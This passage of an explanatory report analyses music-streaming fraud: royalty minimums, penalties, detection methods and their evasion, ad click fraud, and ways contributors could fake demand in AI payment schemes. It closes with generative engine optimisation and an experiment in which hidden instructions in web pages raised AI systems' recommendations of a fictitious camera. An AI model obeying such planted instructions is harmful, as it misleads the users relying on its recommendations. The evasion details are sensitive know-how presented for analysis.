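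Rolling Stone India reported that one aim of the new rules was to deter people from uploading huge numbers of tracks and collecting a little from each. Smith's plan would have cleared the minimum. His 2017 estimate comes to 241 million plays a year, or about 1,200 for each of 200,000 songs. His 1,040 accounts could also have given every song far more than 50 listeners.

But he used several services, and the minimum applies only to plays on Spotify. If he had divided his plays equally among four services, each of the 200,000 songs would have had only about 300 plays a year on Spotify. He could have solved this by using only 60,000 songs there, which would have given each about 1,000 plays a year, or fewer than three a day.

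The timing of the plays would have mattered more. VUT explains that Spotify doesn't pay retroactively for plays in the months before a track qualifies. A song with 100 plays a month reaches 1,000 in its tenth month, so it earns nothing for the first nine. But if a new song gets 1,000 plays in its first month, Spotify pays for all of them. A fraudster can avoid losing money to the minimum by concentrating on one batch of songs at a time, at about 33 plays a day per song, but a new musician whose audience grows slowly can't.

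The rule also leaves songwriters' royalties unchanged. Someone who owns both the recording and the composition, as Smith did, can still collect those royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays.

The money Spotify withholds goes to other tracks in the pool and amounts to about $40 million a year, according to Gizmodo. Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024) argues that the affected artists lose little. It says tracks below the minimum account for 0.5% of all plays and earn an average of $0.02 a month, which often reaches no one because of withdrawal limits and bank fees. That average doesn't quite fit the $40 million figure, since it would take about 167 million tracks to earn that much in a year, and Spotify describes "tens of millions".

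Losses can be larger for someone who owns many rarely played tracks. VUT compares two labels that each have 500,000 plays. The first has 1,000 songs with 500 plays each, and the second has 500 songs with 1,000 plays each. Only the second gets paid. At 0.3 cents a play, the first label loses $1,500 a year. Long works are also at a disadvantage, because a 30-minute classical piece counts as one play, just like a three-minute song.

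VUT also objects that the minimum makes fraud more profitable, since fraudsters above it receive part of the money taken from small artists. This is true, but the effect is tiny. Moving 0.5% of the pool raises pay for everyone above the minimum by about 0.5%, which would have added roughly $6,000 to the $1.2 million a year that Smith hoped to make.

As an alternative, VUT suggests holding the money for a track's first 999 plays in trust and paying it once the track qualifies. It also suggests applying the minimum to a rights holder's whole catalogue. That would protect the label with 1,000 rarely played songs, but a fraudster with 200,000 such songs would qualify just as easily.

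### Charges for fake plays

Spotify's charges for artificial plays threaten Smith's method more than its minimum does. In April 2024, Spotify began charging labels and distributors €10 a month for each track with a high level of artificial plays. TuneCore, a distributor, passes the charge on to the account holder for every month in which Spotify flags the track. Another distributor, Sepulchral Silence, says in *Spotify and the penalties for Artificial Streaming* that the charge applies when at least 90% of a track's plays are artificial.

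A song with 1,200 plays a year earns about 30 cents a month at 0.3 cents a play. If we treat a euro as a dollar, one charge cancels almost three years of that income. A fraudster with thousands of such songs would lose money if Spotify flagged more than about 3% of them each month, even before paying for the accounts. A song with 100,000 fake plays a month would earn $300, far more than the charge, but so many plays would also attract more attention. Smith avoided that attention by spreading his plays across many songs, which a flat charge per track makes more expensive.

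This works only if somebody can collect the money. Distributors planned to pass the charges on to whoever uploaded the music, according to Hapilos' *Spotify Plans to Charge for*. They may recover it from a fraudster who has earnings in the system or a real bank account on file. Otherwise, the distributor pays, which at least gives it a reason to check its customers more carefully.

The charges can also fall on innocent musicians. EmuBands' *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines* describes artists who had to pay €10 because someone had, without their knowledge, added their tracks to playlists that bots were playing. Little-known musicians are the most exposed because it takes fewer fake plays to bring their tracks to the 90% level. A track with 100 real plays in a month reaches it with 900 bot plays, whereas a track with 10,000 real plays would need 90,000. A rival could use bots to make a little-known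 artist pay.

Apple Music instead charges a percentage of the royalties that the fake plays would have earned. Apple introduced these penalties in 2022 at 5% to 25%. In February 2026 it doubled them to between 10% and 50%, 9to5Mac reported. Apple also refuses to pay for the fake plays.

A percentage charge has little effect on a fraudster who usually escapes detection. Suppose someone's fake plays are worth $1 million and Apple catches half of them. The fraudster keeps $500,000 from the rest and owes at most $250,000. Leaving aside the cost of the accounts, a fraudster facing the highest charge loses money only if Apple catches more than two-thirds of the fake plays. Under the old maximum of 25%, Apple would have had to catch more than 80%.

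### Fraud rates after the changes

Deezer found that about 7% of plays were fraudulent in 2022, before it introduced the cap. In 2025 the figure was 8%, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), although the new model covered around 89% of plays by the end of that year. Better detection also raises this figure, so the lack of a decline doesn't prove that the cap failed. A cap can also reduce the profit from fake plays without reducing their number, especially when people buy them to look popular.

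The number of AI-generated songs also rose over this period. By June 2026 Deezer was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and it judged that up to 85% of plays on such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Without the cap, fraud might have grown faster.

Apple reported a much lower rate than Deezer, 0.3%, after adopting its 2022 policy, and Spotify put its rate below 1%, according to 9to5Mac. Radio X reported that the fake plays on Apple's service came from more than 85,000 albums and that Apple's penalties had worked on some of the distributors it flagged. But each company decides which plays to call fraudulent, so Apple's lower figure could mean it has less fraud than Deezer or that it catches less of it.

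## How well do music and advertising systems catch fake use?

Charging for fake plays deters fraud only if the music service can detect them. Services look for signs of fraud in how accounts behave, which accounts play the same tracks, where accounts connect from, and what the audio contains. Researchers have published error rates for the audio tests, which are very accurate on music like their training data and much less accurate on altered or unfamiliar recordings. The services keep their other methods largely secret. Advertisers also face fake clicks, but they can compare the clicks they pay for with the sales they make.

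### Listening patterns

A streaming service knows what each account plays, when, and for how long, so it can work out what normal listening looks like and flag accounts that differ too much from it. An account would stand out if it played 636 songs a day without a break for sleep, as Michael Smith planned, or if it stopped every song as soon as the song had played long enough to count.

Ghosh and colleagues report that Spotify's own models combine listening patterns with other information, such as the location of the internet connection. The survey *Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media* (2020) describes an earlier method for telling bots from humans on SoundCloud.

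A fraudster can get around such checks by making each account play less. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) assumes that the service misses each fake user's plays up to a certain number and catches the rest. The paper argues that this limit keeps the total number of fake plays bounded even when the service can't fully control the fraud. Under a pro-rata pool, each extra fake play makes every play worth less, until another fake account would no longer earn back its cost.

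The bound can be very high, though. Take the hypothetical service from the previous section, with 1,000 real subscribers who each pay €10 a month, of which €7 goes to rights holders, and play 300 tracks. Suppose a fraudster can make 1,000 plays a month from each fake account without being noticed. The first account earns €23. Each further account adds less, and the 400th adds about €10, which only just covers its fee. With 400 accounts:

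1,400 × €7 = €9,800 in the pool

400,000 ÷ 700,000 = 57% of all plays

57% × €9,800 = €5,600 for the fraudster

€5,600 − (400 × €10) = €1,600 profit

More than half the plays on the service are now fake, and the other artists receive €4,200 instead of €7,000.

A stricter limit greatly reduces the fraudster's profit. If the service catches everything above 500 plays per account, the fraudster does best with about 148 accounts and makes only about €110. If it catches everything above 429 plays, no account can earn back its fee. The service can therefore make the fraud unprofitable without finding every fake account, by forcing each one to play too little to cover its fee.

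A streaming service can't identify bots by counting plays alone. Deezer's average user plays 600 tracks a month, so a limit of 429 would flag many real people. The service needs other evidence to tell a bot that plays 600 tracks from a person who does the same.

### Links between accounts, tracks and devices

Smith spread his plays over so many songs that no single song looked suspicious. A service can still find this kind of fraud by looking at which accounts play the same songs. A thousand strangers are very unlikely to all like the same 50,000 unknown songs, especially if nobody else plays them.

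A service can look for such groups by treating its records as a network that links each account to every track it plays. Ghosh and colleagues mention graph neural networks, models that learn from such networks, among the methods researchers have tried against fraud.

Fraudsters can hide the pattern by having their accounts play popular songs too, but this reduces their income. In the example above, one account with 1,000 undetected plays earns €23. If half of them go to popular songs by other people, it earns about €11.60, barely more than its fee. Fraudsters who hijack an account don't pay that fee.

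The same method can also flag real fans. If 50 people discover a new band and play its only album all week, their accounts look much like those in a small ring of bots.

Device and network data can help to distinguish fake accounts from real fans. Fifty fans probably have their own phones, so 50 accounts that share one computer, payment card or internet address probably belong to one operation. *This Masquerade* (Soni, Sinner and colleagues, 2025), a panel discussion among a journalist and three lawyers, covers several such checks. Katherine Reilly, a former federal prosecutor who supervised the charges against Smith, suggests looking at where the members of a family plan are. If one listens in the Philippines and another in Mexico, she says, they are probably not a family, or at least deserve a second look.

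A real family with a daughter studying abroad would fail that test, while a fraudster could pass it by using virtual private networks (VPNs) to make all six members appear to live in the same town. Reilly says fraudsters now combine VPNs with false identities so that one person looks like hundreds of unrelated people. A service can treat IP addresses that belong to known VPN companies as suspicious, but many honest subscribers also use VPNs.

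No streaming service appears to have published how often its account checks miss a bot or flag a real listener. Smith's case suggests that these checks vary a lot between services. According to Reilly, one service identified what Smith was doing and quickly removed him, but he lasted much longer on the next.

### Audio fingerprints

Some fraudsters upload other people's recordings as their own. Services can catch these uploads with audio fingerprints, compact descriptions of recordings that a computer can compare with millions of others.

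A common way to identify a recording is to find the strongest frequencies at each moment and measure the time between these peaks. For example, a recording might have a peak at 1,000 hertz (vibrations per second), followed half a second later by one at 1,500 hertz. Many songs will contain that pair, but an upload that has hundreds of the same pairs in the same order is almost certainly the same recording, even with some added noise.

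Changing the speed defeats the simplest version of this method. If someone plays the recording 25% faster, the peaks move to 1,250 and 1,875 hertz and come 0.4 seconds apart, so none of the three numbers match. The Danish fraudster who changed the tempo and length of other artists' tracks could have used this trick. A better system can compare ratios instead, because the higher peak's frequency is 1.5 times the lower one's at any speed.

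Jon Glass, who leads digital legal affairs at Warner Music Group, told the panel that services now filter out sped-up, slowed-down and pitch-shifted copies of Warner's tracks, although people still upload them.

Fingerprints can't catch new songs, such as Smith's AI-generated ones, because these songs match nothing in any database. Fraudsters can therefore use AI to cheaply produce songs that pass the copyright filter.

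### Classifiers for AI-generated audio

At Deezer, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin built a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell AI-generated recordings from human-made ones. In January 2025 they reported 99.8% accuracy in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*. They described this as surprisingly easy but warned that a good test score was "not the end of the story", since people could alter the audio or use a generator not represented in the training examples.

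Researchers at Deezer later explained why generated music can be easy to detect. Many music generators first produce a compressed version of a song, with relatively few numbers per second, and then expand it in stages into full audio. The expansion repeats small patterns at regular intervals, which adds faint peaks at predictable frequencies. The positions of these peaks depend on the generator's design, not on the songs it learned from. A detector can average the strength of each frequency over time, subtract the smooth background, and check whether peaks remain in the expected places.

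This also explains why changing a track's speed hurts detection so much. Playing the track 25% faster moves a peak from 8,000 to 10,000 hertz, where the detector isn't trained to find one. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two Deezer researchers, measured the effect on songs from the AI music generator Suno. The team trained the older detector on unaltered tracks and tested it on tracks played at 0.7 to 1.4 times their normal speed. The paper's results imply that the detector caught only about 0.4% of the AI tracks. Anyone can change a track's speed with free software, and many people do so for artistic reasons or to fit a TikTok video.

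To handle speed changes, Dugelay and colleagues put the frequencies on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying every frequency by 1.25 shifts the whole pattern of peaks sideways without changing its shape. The detector slides a learned pattern along the scale to find where it fits best. If it fits well there, the detector labels the track as AI-generated, and the position shows how much someone changed the speed.

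After training on speed-altered tracks, the new detector caught about 98% of the altered Suno songs. Of the tracks it flagged, 98.9% were AI-generated. If the test had equal numbers of AI and human tracks, like the full dataset, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the human ones.

The new detector is only a narrow fix. The results imply that it caught only about 16% of the Suno tracks when the team shifted their pitch without changing their length, although lowering the threshold for flagging a track might catch many of those it missed. The team didn't test equalisation or compression. It also trained the detector on only three generators, and says that covering others requires retraining.

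Liu, Meerza and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in *MUSEBENCH* (2026). They collected more than 361,000 tracks, including human recordings and the output of ten generators, and compared 11 detectors. They trained nine of the detectors on part of the collection and used the other two, both commercial products, as sold. The five best detectors were at least 99.5% accurate on unaltered tracks from the same collection.

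The team then altered the AI tracks to see how many the detectors would miss. It also tested for false alarms on 8,672 human-made tracks uploaded to a different music archive before 2010, when none of these generators existed. The table gives the results for five of the detectors. The one based on Deezer's method looks for the peaks described above, and the others are neural networks that learn their own cues.

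| Detector | AI tracks missed after MP3 compression | AI tracks missed after pitch or time changes | Unfamiliar human tracks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's method | 12.3% | 93.6% | 5.6% |
| AST | 24.9% | 4.2% | 20.2% |
| M5 | 15.2% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| ResNet18+Spec | 0.9% | 11.3% | over 40% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.2% | 17.0% | over 40% |

None of these detectors does well on every test. ResNet18+Spec and ConvNeXt almost never flagged human music from the collection they had trained on, but they flagged more than 40% of the human music from the other archive. They had probably learned some features of how the first collection sounded as well as some features of AI music. Deezer's method raised the fewest false alarms, but it missed nearly all the AI tracks after a change in pitch or timing. Liu and colleagues suggest that it did well on the human tracks partly because it tends to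 classify music as human.

The commercial detectors did worse than the best research models, even on unaltered tracks. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of the AI music, though 98.6% of the tracks it flagged were AI-made. Resemble AI, which is better known for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 70.8% of the human music. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both, because they had not trained on the same collection, but their results are closer to what a distributor would get by buying a detector and using it on its own catalogue.

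Someone who knows how a detector works can evade it even more often. Liu and colleagues calculated tiny changes to the audio that would mislead M5 and another detector that reads the raw sound wave, and M5 then missed 92.4% of AI tracks. The same changes worked poorly on detectors that use a picture of the sound's frequencies, which missed about 9% to 12%. A fraudster would therefore need some idea of which type of detector a service uses, which is one reason for services to keep that secret.

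Works that combine human and AI contributions are another difficulty. In a test on human recordings remixed by an AI model, Deezer's method missed 36.8% of the remixes and ResNet18+Spec missed none. Whether a service should catch these works depends on its rules, since a musician may have written the song and used AI only for the arrangement.

Being AI-generated doesn't make a song fraudulent. Patra Sinner, general counsel of the distributor Symphonic, warned the panel against treating everyone who uses AI as a fraudster. Even a perfect AI classifier would flag an honest musician who uses Suno, and it would have missed the Danish fraudster, who used human recordings. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays on fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, so AI audio is a useful clue about where to look, but a service still has to check who is playing the track.

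### What false alarms cost

Even a detector with low error rates can wrongly accuse more people than it catches if fraud is rare. Imagine a million tracks, of which 1% are fraudulent. A detector catches 95% of the fraudulent tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

95% × 10,000 = 9,500 fraudulent tracks flagged

1% × 990,000 = 9,900 honest tracks flagged

More than half of the flagged tracks are honest. If the service fined everyone the detector flagged, it would fine more honest musicians than fraudsters. The result changes quickly when fraud is more common:

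| Fraudulent share of the million tracks | Fraudulent tracks flagged | Honest tracks flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 1% |

A service can flag fewer honest tracks by applying a detector only to tracks that already look suspicious for another reason. If a second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it would flag 9,025 fraudulent tracks and only 99 honest ones among the 19,400 flagged in the first example. But real checks aren't fully independent. If a stranger aims bots at an honest musician's song, the listening patterns, the shared devices and the sudden rise in plays will all look suspicious at once.

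Liu and colleagues found false alarm rates well above 1% on unfamiliar music. Among 990,000 honest human recordings, a 5.6% rate would produce about 55,000 wrong flags, and a 20.2% rate about 200,000. Dugelay and colleagues warn that wrongly labelling a human work can cause "irreparable financial and reputational harm". They recommend that a person review the evidence and that no service punish anyone based on a detection score alone.

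Sinner has seen how fake plays can put an honest musician under suspicion. Before she joined Symphonic, she managed a new artist whose plays shot up over a weekend. A marketing company whose offer she had declined had turned on fake plays anyway. It stopped after a few days and asked to be paid. She was afraid that the streaming services would notice and that reporting the plays would only draw more attention to the artist. She doesn't mention any penalty, but EmuBands describes artists who had to pay €10 after bots played their tracks.

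Such artists would probably struggle to prove their innocence. The streaming service has the account data but is reluctant to reveal much about how it detects fraud. The distributor, which usually deals with the artist, receives only part of the data. Sinner says this makes it difficult to penalise a client or withdraw a service, because clients respond by asking for proof. Smith also asked for proof, and he blamed promotion companies. A useful appeal would have to let someone independent see the service's evidence, because an honest musician and a fraudster can give the same explanation.

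### Alliances and the Copyright Office inquiry

Smith stayed in business for years partly because he could take his music elsewhere whenever a distributor or service caught him. The music industry has since set up two groups meant to make this harder.

The Music Fights Fraud Alliance began in 2023 with a core of distributors and now includes record labels and music publishers. Amazon Music and Spotify were among its founders, according to Ghosh and colleagues. It works with the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance, which had already helped banks share information about cybercrime. Sinner told the panel that members built a system for pooling anonymised data. The early talks were difficult because the members compete with each other and must protect their clients' data.

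The second group deals more directly with who may upload music. On 14 September 2026, IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, launched the Streaming Integrity Initiative (Fielding, 2026, *Music distributors agree to new anti-fraud measures*). Distributors make five promises under it: to verify uploaders' identity and rights, to screen tracks before release, to investigate suspicious rises in plays and act against repeat offenders, to share data where the law allows, and to keep auditing their own systems (Houghton, 2026, *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*).

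Universal, Sony and Warner have signed, along with distributors such as CD Baby, Symphonic and RouteNote. DistroKid, TuneCore and its parent company Believe, TikTok's SoundOn, UnitedMasters, ONErpm, Stem, LANDR and Amuse had not signed at launch. DistroKid's absence matters most because it handles 30% to 40% of new music uploads worldwide, by Houghton's estimate. A fraudster who fails an identity check at CD Baby can still try one of the companies that had not signed.

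The companies that haven't signed don't necessarily let everyone in. Houghton notes that some of them belong to the Music Fights Fraud Alliance. Universal, which has signed, sued DistroKid in the week of the launch, accusing it of enabling mass uploads of unauthorised AI-generated content, so the two were unlikely to join the same campaign that week.

Symphonic pays an outside company each time it verifies someone's identity, and Sinner says some artists never earn enough to cover that cost. A distributor that skips the check can charge less or keep more, so honest but careless distributors have an advantage over careful ones unless nearly all of them do the checks.

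Checking uploaders' identities might not have stopped Smith, a real musician who used his own name with distributors. It should work better against someone who opens a new account under another name after a ban, if distributors share what they know.

The US government is now trying to find out how well any of this works. On 7 October 2026, the day after Smith's sentence, the Copyright Office opened a public inquiry at the request of Congress. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Music Streaming Fraud*, it asks:

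- how common streaming fraud is on different services and how it affects the music industry
- what contributes to it
- what resources and methods people use against it, and how effective they are
- whether voluntary measures, new laws or new regulations could help.

The US Copyright Office also wants evidence on how fraud relates to AI-generated music and on ways to recover stolen royalties and ban offenders permanently (Houghton, 2026, *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud*). First comments were due by 23 November, and replies are due by 21 December. If streaming services submit error rates for their account checks, outsiders will be able to compare those rates for the first time.

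### Fake clicks in advertising

Online advertisers often pay by use as well. Suppose an advertiser pays $1 for each click on an ad, with 30 cents going to the advertising network and 70 cents to the owner of the website that shows it. If the owner runs a bot that clicks the ad 1,000 times a day, the owner earns $700 a day and the advertiser loses $1,000. Other advertisers pay by the view, so the bot only has to load the page. Some people also click on a competitor's ads to use up its budget.

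Unlike musicians, advertisers have their own record of sales. If 2% of real visitors buy something, 1,000 clicks should produce about 20 sales. If they produce only 10, the advertiser has reason to ask whether half the visitors were fake, though a poor ad could have the same effect.

The advertising industry uses the term "invalid traffic" for views and clicks that don't come from a genuinely interested person. The Media Rating Council, a US body that sets standards for measuring audiences, divides it into two types. Routine checks can find general invalid traffic, for instance by comparing visitors with lists of known data centres and self-identified crawlers. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes more analysis to detect, because it includes bots that imitate people, infected home computers, and ads that falsely appear to run on a respected website.

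Two schemes that US prosecutors made public in 2018 show how fraudsters get past routine checks. Methbot's operators rented more than 1,900 servers in data centres but registered the servers' internet addresses to look like home connections. They also pretended that their ads appeared on thousands of well-known websites. Prosecutors said advertisers paid more than $7 million for these views. The group behind 3ve infected more than 1.7 million computers with malicious software and used them to generate traffic, for which advertisers paid more than $29 million. Because this traffic came from real home internet addresses, checking it against a list of data centres couldn't catch it. A US jury convicted Methbot's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

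Advertisers can now check more easily whether a seller represents a website. Since 2017, publishers have been able to post a public file called ads.txt that lists the companies allowed to sell their advertising space. If a seller offers space on a newspaper's website, the buyer's software looks for the seller's account number in the newspaper's file and rejects the offer if the number isn't there. Advertising exchanges publish a related file, sellers.json, that lists the businesses behind the accounts they pay. Together, the files let a buyer trace payments from the exchange to the website.

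The files that list a website's ad sellers don't show whether its visitors are people. A fraudster can set up a new website, list its sellers correctly, and send bots to it. The files also help only if buyers check them and the businesses named in them are real. The music industry's identity checks have the same weakness, because a verified musician can still buy fake plays.

An advertising network can remove suspicious clicks before billing the advertiser, or credit the advertiser if someone discovers the fraud later. If the network has already paid the website's owner, it has to recover the money or bear the loss itself, and an owner who used a false name may be gone by then.

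A platform may also apply different standards to the numbers it shows and the numbers it charges for. Marciel, Cuevas and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals*, tested how five major video sites handle fake views. They found that views YouTube had identified as fake and removed from a video's public counter could still earn money from ads. The finding is more than ten years old, so it doesn't establish how YouTube bills today, but it shows that a correct public count doesn't guarantee correct payments.

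Advertisers can avoid paying for fake clicks by paying per sale instead of per click. If one in 50 clicks from real visitors leads to a sale, paying $50 per sale costs the advertiser the same as paying $1 per click, but a bot that only clicks earns its operator nothing under the per-sale scheme.

Fraudsters can adapt to this too. If the product costs $40 and the commission is $50, the website's owner can buy it and make $10, or return it after collecting the commission. The advertiser can prevent both by keeping the commission below its profit on the sale and paying only after the return period ends. It is harder to stop someone from claiming credit for a sale that would have happened anyway, for example by secretly marking a shopper's browser as having come from their website. Because the sale is real, looking for bots won't expose the fraud.

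### Who gains when fraud goes uncounted?

Advertising networks, like music distributors, usually take a percentage of the money that passes through them, so they earn more when fake use goes unnoticed. In the example above, the network makes $300 a day from the bot's clicks. If it puts in the work to find the fraud and then refunds the advertiser, it loses that commission.

Streaming services have less to gain from fake use, even though they keep part of the fees from fake subscriptions. Glass argues that they have to pay to store the many unwanted tracks, and that services and labels now largely agree about the problem. Record labels also want accurate counts because they use them to decide which new artists to sign. Sinner adds that no distributor or service wants to be in the news for the next big fraud.

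Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that streaming fraud costs $300 million a year, while Beatdapp, which sells fraud detection, puts the figure at $2 billion. Outsiders don't have the services' data, so they can't tell how much of the gap comes from growth in fraud and how much from the way each figure was calculated.

The musicians who lose the money can't see the account data, and Reilly considers them least able to identify the fraud. She thinks the law could give companies a stronger reason to look for it. Prosecutors charged only Smith, but in her view a distributor or service that saw clear warning signs and deliberately avoided finding out more could also face criminal charges.

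## Could contributors fake demand for their own data?

A contributor can fake use of their work without changing the work itself. They can prompt a model for outputs that resemble it, or send crawlers and questions to their own web pages. This loses money if the contributor pays for each fake use, but it can make money if a flat subscription covers thousands of them.

### When the user pays for each output

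The speech-generation company ElevenLabs already pays people who share a model of their own voice. Under its *Voice Library Addendum*, the reward depends on how much text customers turn into speech with that voice and how much they pay per character.

Suppose a customer pays $1 for an output and the owner of the voice receives 30 cents. An owner who orders that output loses 70 cents each time.

Prepaid plans can change this result. Suppose a $20 plan includes 100 outputs but the average customer uses only 50, so the company earns 40 cents per output used. If it pays voice owners 60% of that, or 24 cents, an owner who buys a plan and uses all 100 outputs on their own voice receives $24 for $20. The owner profits only when their percentage share is higher than the percentage of the plan that customers normally use. At a 30% share, the owner would get back $12.

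### When subscriptions feed a pool

Suppose an AI service has 10,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month and make 100 outputs. The company puts 30% of the fees, or $6 per subscriber, into a pro-rata pool. A contributor opens one more account and makes 3,000 outputs, with prompts chosen so that 40% of them are credited to the contributor's work:

10,001 × $6 = $60,006 in the pool

40% × 3,000 = 1,200 credited outputs

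1,200 ÷ 1,003,000 × $60,006 = $72 for the contributor

The contributor makes $52 after paying for the account. Under user-centric payment, they could receive at most 40% of the account's own $6, or $2.40, and would lose $17.60.

Each credited output in the pool is worth about 6 cents, so the contributor needs 333 of them to recover the $20. In general:

credited outputs needed = average outputs per subscriber × fee ÷ part of the fee that enters the pool

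At 40% credit, 333 credited outputs take 833 prompts a month, or about 28 a day. An enthusiastic honest user could make that many.

The model in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* gives the same threshold for an artist with almost no real listeners. Popular artists need more fake plays to profit, because each fake play lowers the value of their real ones. In the AI example, a contributor who has 20% of all honest outputs would gain $37 from the fake account instead of $72, and one who has 40% would gain only $2.40.

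A scheme that passes more of the fee to contributors is easier to cheat. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced a $5 monthly subscription called Comet Plus in August 2025. It promised publishers 80% of the revenue, divided by how much traffic their content drives, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025). With $4 of every $5 going into the pool, a fake subscriber would break even at 1.25 times the average use, if every event counted equally. Search Engine Journal quotes Perplexity's list of paid events as "human visits, search citations, and agent actions", and a publisher with an account could try to produce all three. Digiday reported a pool of $42.5 million. If Perplexity pays this out on top of subscription fees, each event is worth more and the break-even point is lower.

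The payment rule determines how much credit a contributor can get for each prompt. If users choose a voice by name, its owner gets all the credit. Under a top-k rule with equal shares and k = 100, someone with one song can get at most 1% of the credit for each output. Their 3,000 prompts would then earn $1.80, and they would need 40 of the top 100 songs to get 40% of the credit.

AI companies have a stronger reason than music services to limit heavy use, since every output takes computing power. If each output costs the company 1 cent, the fake account costs $30 to serve, but the company keeps only $14 of the fee. A limit of 800 outputs a month would save the company money and make this fraud unprofitable, though someone who gets full credit for each output could still profit.

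As in music streaming, a fraudster with a free or stolen account has no fee to recover. ElevenLabs pays contributors nothing for speech generated on free accounts. In the example, a fraudster using a stolen account would earn the full $72 from a pro-rata pool. Under user-centric payment, the same account would bring in about $2.30 if its real owner also made 100 outputs that month, so the fraudster would need about 30 stolen accounts to earn as much.

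### Fake crawls and signed crawlers

A publisher who sends their own paying crawler to their own pages is only paying themselves, minus any fees. To profit from pay per crawl, they have to make an AI company pay, either by impersonating its crawler or by getting the real one to visit.

Impersonating a crawler used to be easy, because a crawler gives its name in a line of text called a user-agent string, which anyone can copy. Websites can check the sender's internet address against a published list, but Prosopo (2026), a company that sells bot protection, points out that these lists go out of date.

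*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a stronger check. The crawler's operator creates a pair of digital keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The crawler signs its requests with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

The signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the request, but not that anyone wanted the page or that the AI company used it. It may not even prove which page the crawler requested. According to TinyFish, the signature must cover either the website's host name or the page's full address, as well as the signature's creation and expiry times. A nonce, a single-use value, is recommended but not required. If a crawler signs only the host name, a dishonest publisher could copy the signed request and resend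 it for other pages on the same site until the signature expires. To prevent this, the crawler can sign the full address and include a nonce, and whoever handles the billing can reject repeats.

Signatures can't stop a publisher from using fake questions to draw the real crawler to its pages. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), researchers put pages online and told ChatGPT to fetch them. A publisher could do the same. If each fetch paid 1 cent, 3,000 fetches from a $20 account would bring in $30, and every signature would be genuine. The AI company could reduce the damage by saving a copy of each page, so that repeated questions lead to only one paid fetch.

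### Writing pages for AI search to cite

If AI companies pay for citations, publishers can also try to earn more from real users' questions through generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means changing content so that AI search tools are more likely to cite or use it. The best-known claim about GEO is that it can increase visibility by "up to 40%".

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, traces that figure to an experiment. Researchers gave a model five pages and measured how much of its answer came from each, with extra weight for earlier passages. Adding quotations to a page raised its share from 19.3% to 27.2%. But the researchers supplied the pages, so the experiment doesn't show that quotations help a search tool find a page.

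*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how early a model cited each page and found much less benefit from rewriting. Of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area, only three gave a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For retail products, the best method moved a page up an average of 0.36 places in the citation order, while putting the page first in the list the model read moved it up 2.77 places. The gains from rewriting also shrank as more competitors used the same method.

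Real search results show a similar pattern. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) compared pages on the same website, using 468,037 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. In their main dataset, pages with a paragraph that matched users' questions one standard deviation more closely had 15.5% more citations. Sections of frequently asked questions, which GEO advisers often recommend, made no reliable difference. For ChatGPT, a page's properties explained 2.8% of the variation in citations within a website, while which pages ChatGPT's search retrieved explained 32%. These are correlations, so rewriting a page to match users' questions might not increase its citations by the full 15.5%.

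Rewriting did help somewhat in the experiment that told ChatGPT which pages to fetch. Across 160 test questions, ChatGPT cited the rewritten pages 48% of the time and the originals 39%. At a fixed price per citation, that difference would raise a publisher's income by about 23%, but only for questions where ChatGPT had found the page.

Where contributors publish may matter more than how they rewrite their text. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept and posted about it on public websites that AI search tools often cite. Eight of ten tools cited the posts within a week. The team also paid a GEO seller $14 to promote an invented research topic. The seller published 13 posts, and one AI tool cited one of them within an hour.

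Pages about an invented concept have no competition, since no legitimate page discusses it. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that the AI tools mostly didn't cite the team's posts on other topics.

The method also suits advertising better than collecting citation payments. A scheme that pays the owner of the cited website would pay the public platform, and the post's author would get nothing unless the platform shared the money. When the team posted on its own WordPress site instead, no tool cited the site within a week, even after 40 posts.

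Some people do get their own websites cited. In October 2026 NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive US House races, and about half the answers cited a network of sites posing as local news, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. NPR couldn't identify the operators. The sites promoted candidates, and there is no sign that they earned citation payments. A similar network could earn them, though, if a pay-per-use scheme accepted its sites.

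### Where optimisation becomes deception

Martinez suggests several tests for honest optimisation. The facts must remain true after the rewrite, and the evidence must be genuine. The page must contain no hidden instructions to the model, disclose any commercial interest, and treat competitors fairly. Under these tests, a publisher could move a product's real battery life to the first paragraph but could not invent a customer review.

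In one experiment that Martinez reviews, an attack using hidden instructions raised the rate at which AI systems recommended a fictitious camera from 34% to 59.4%.

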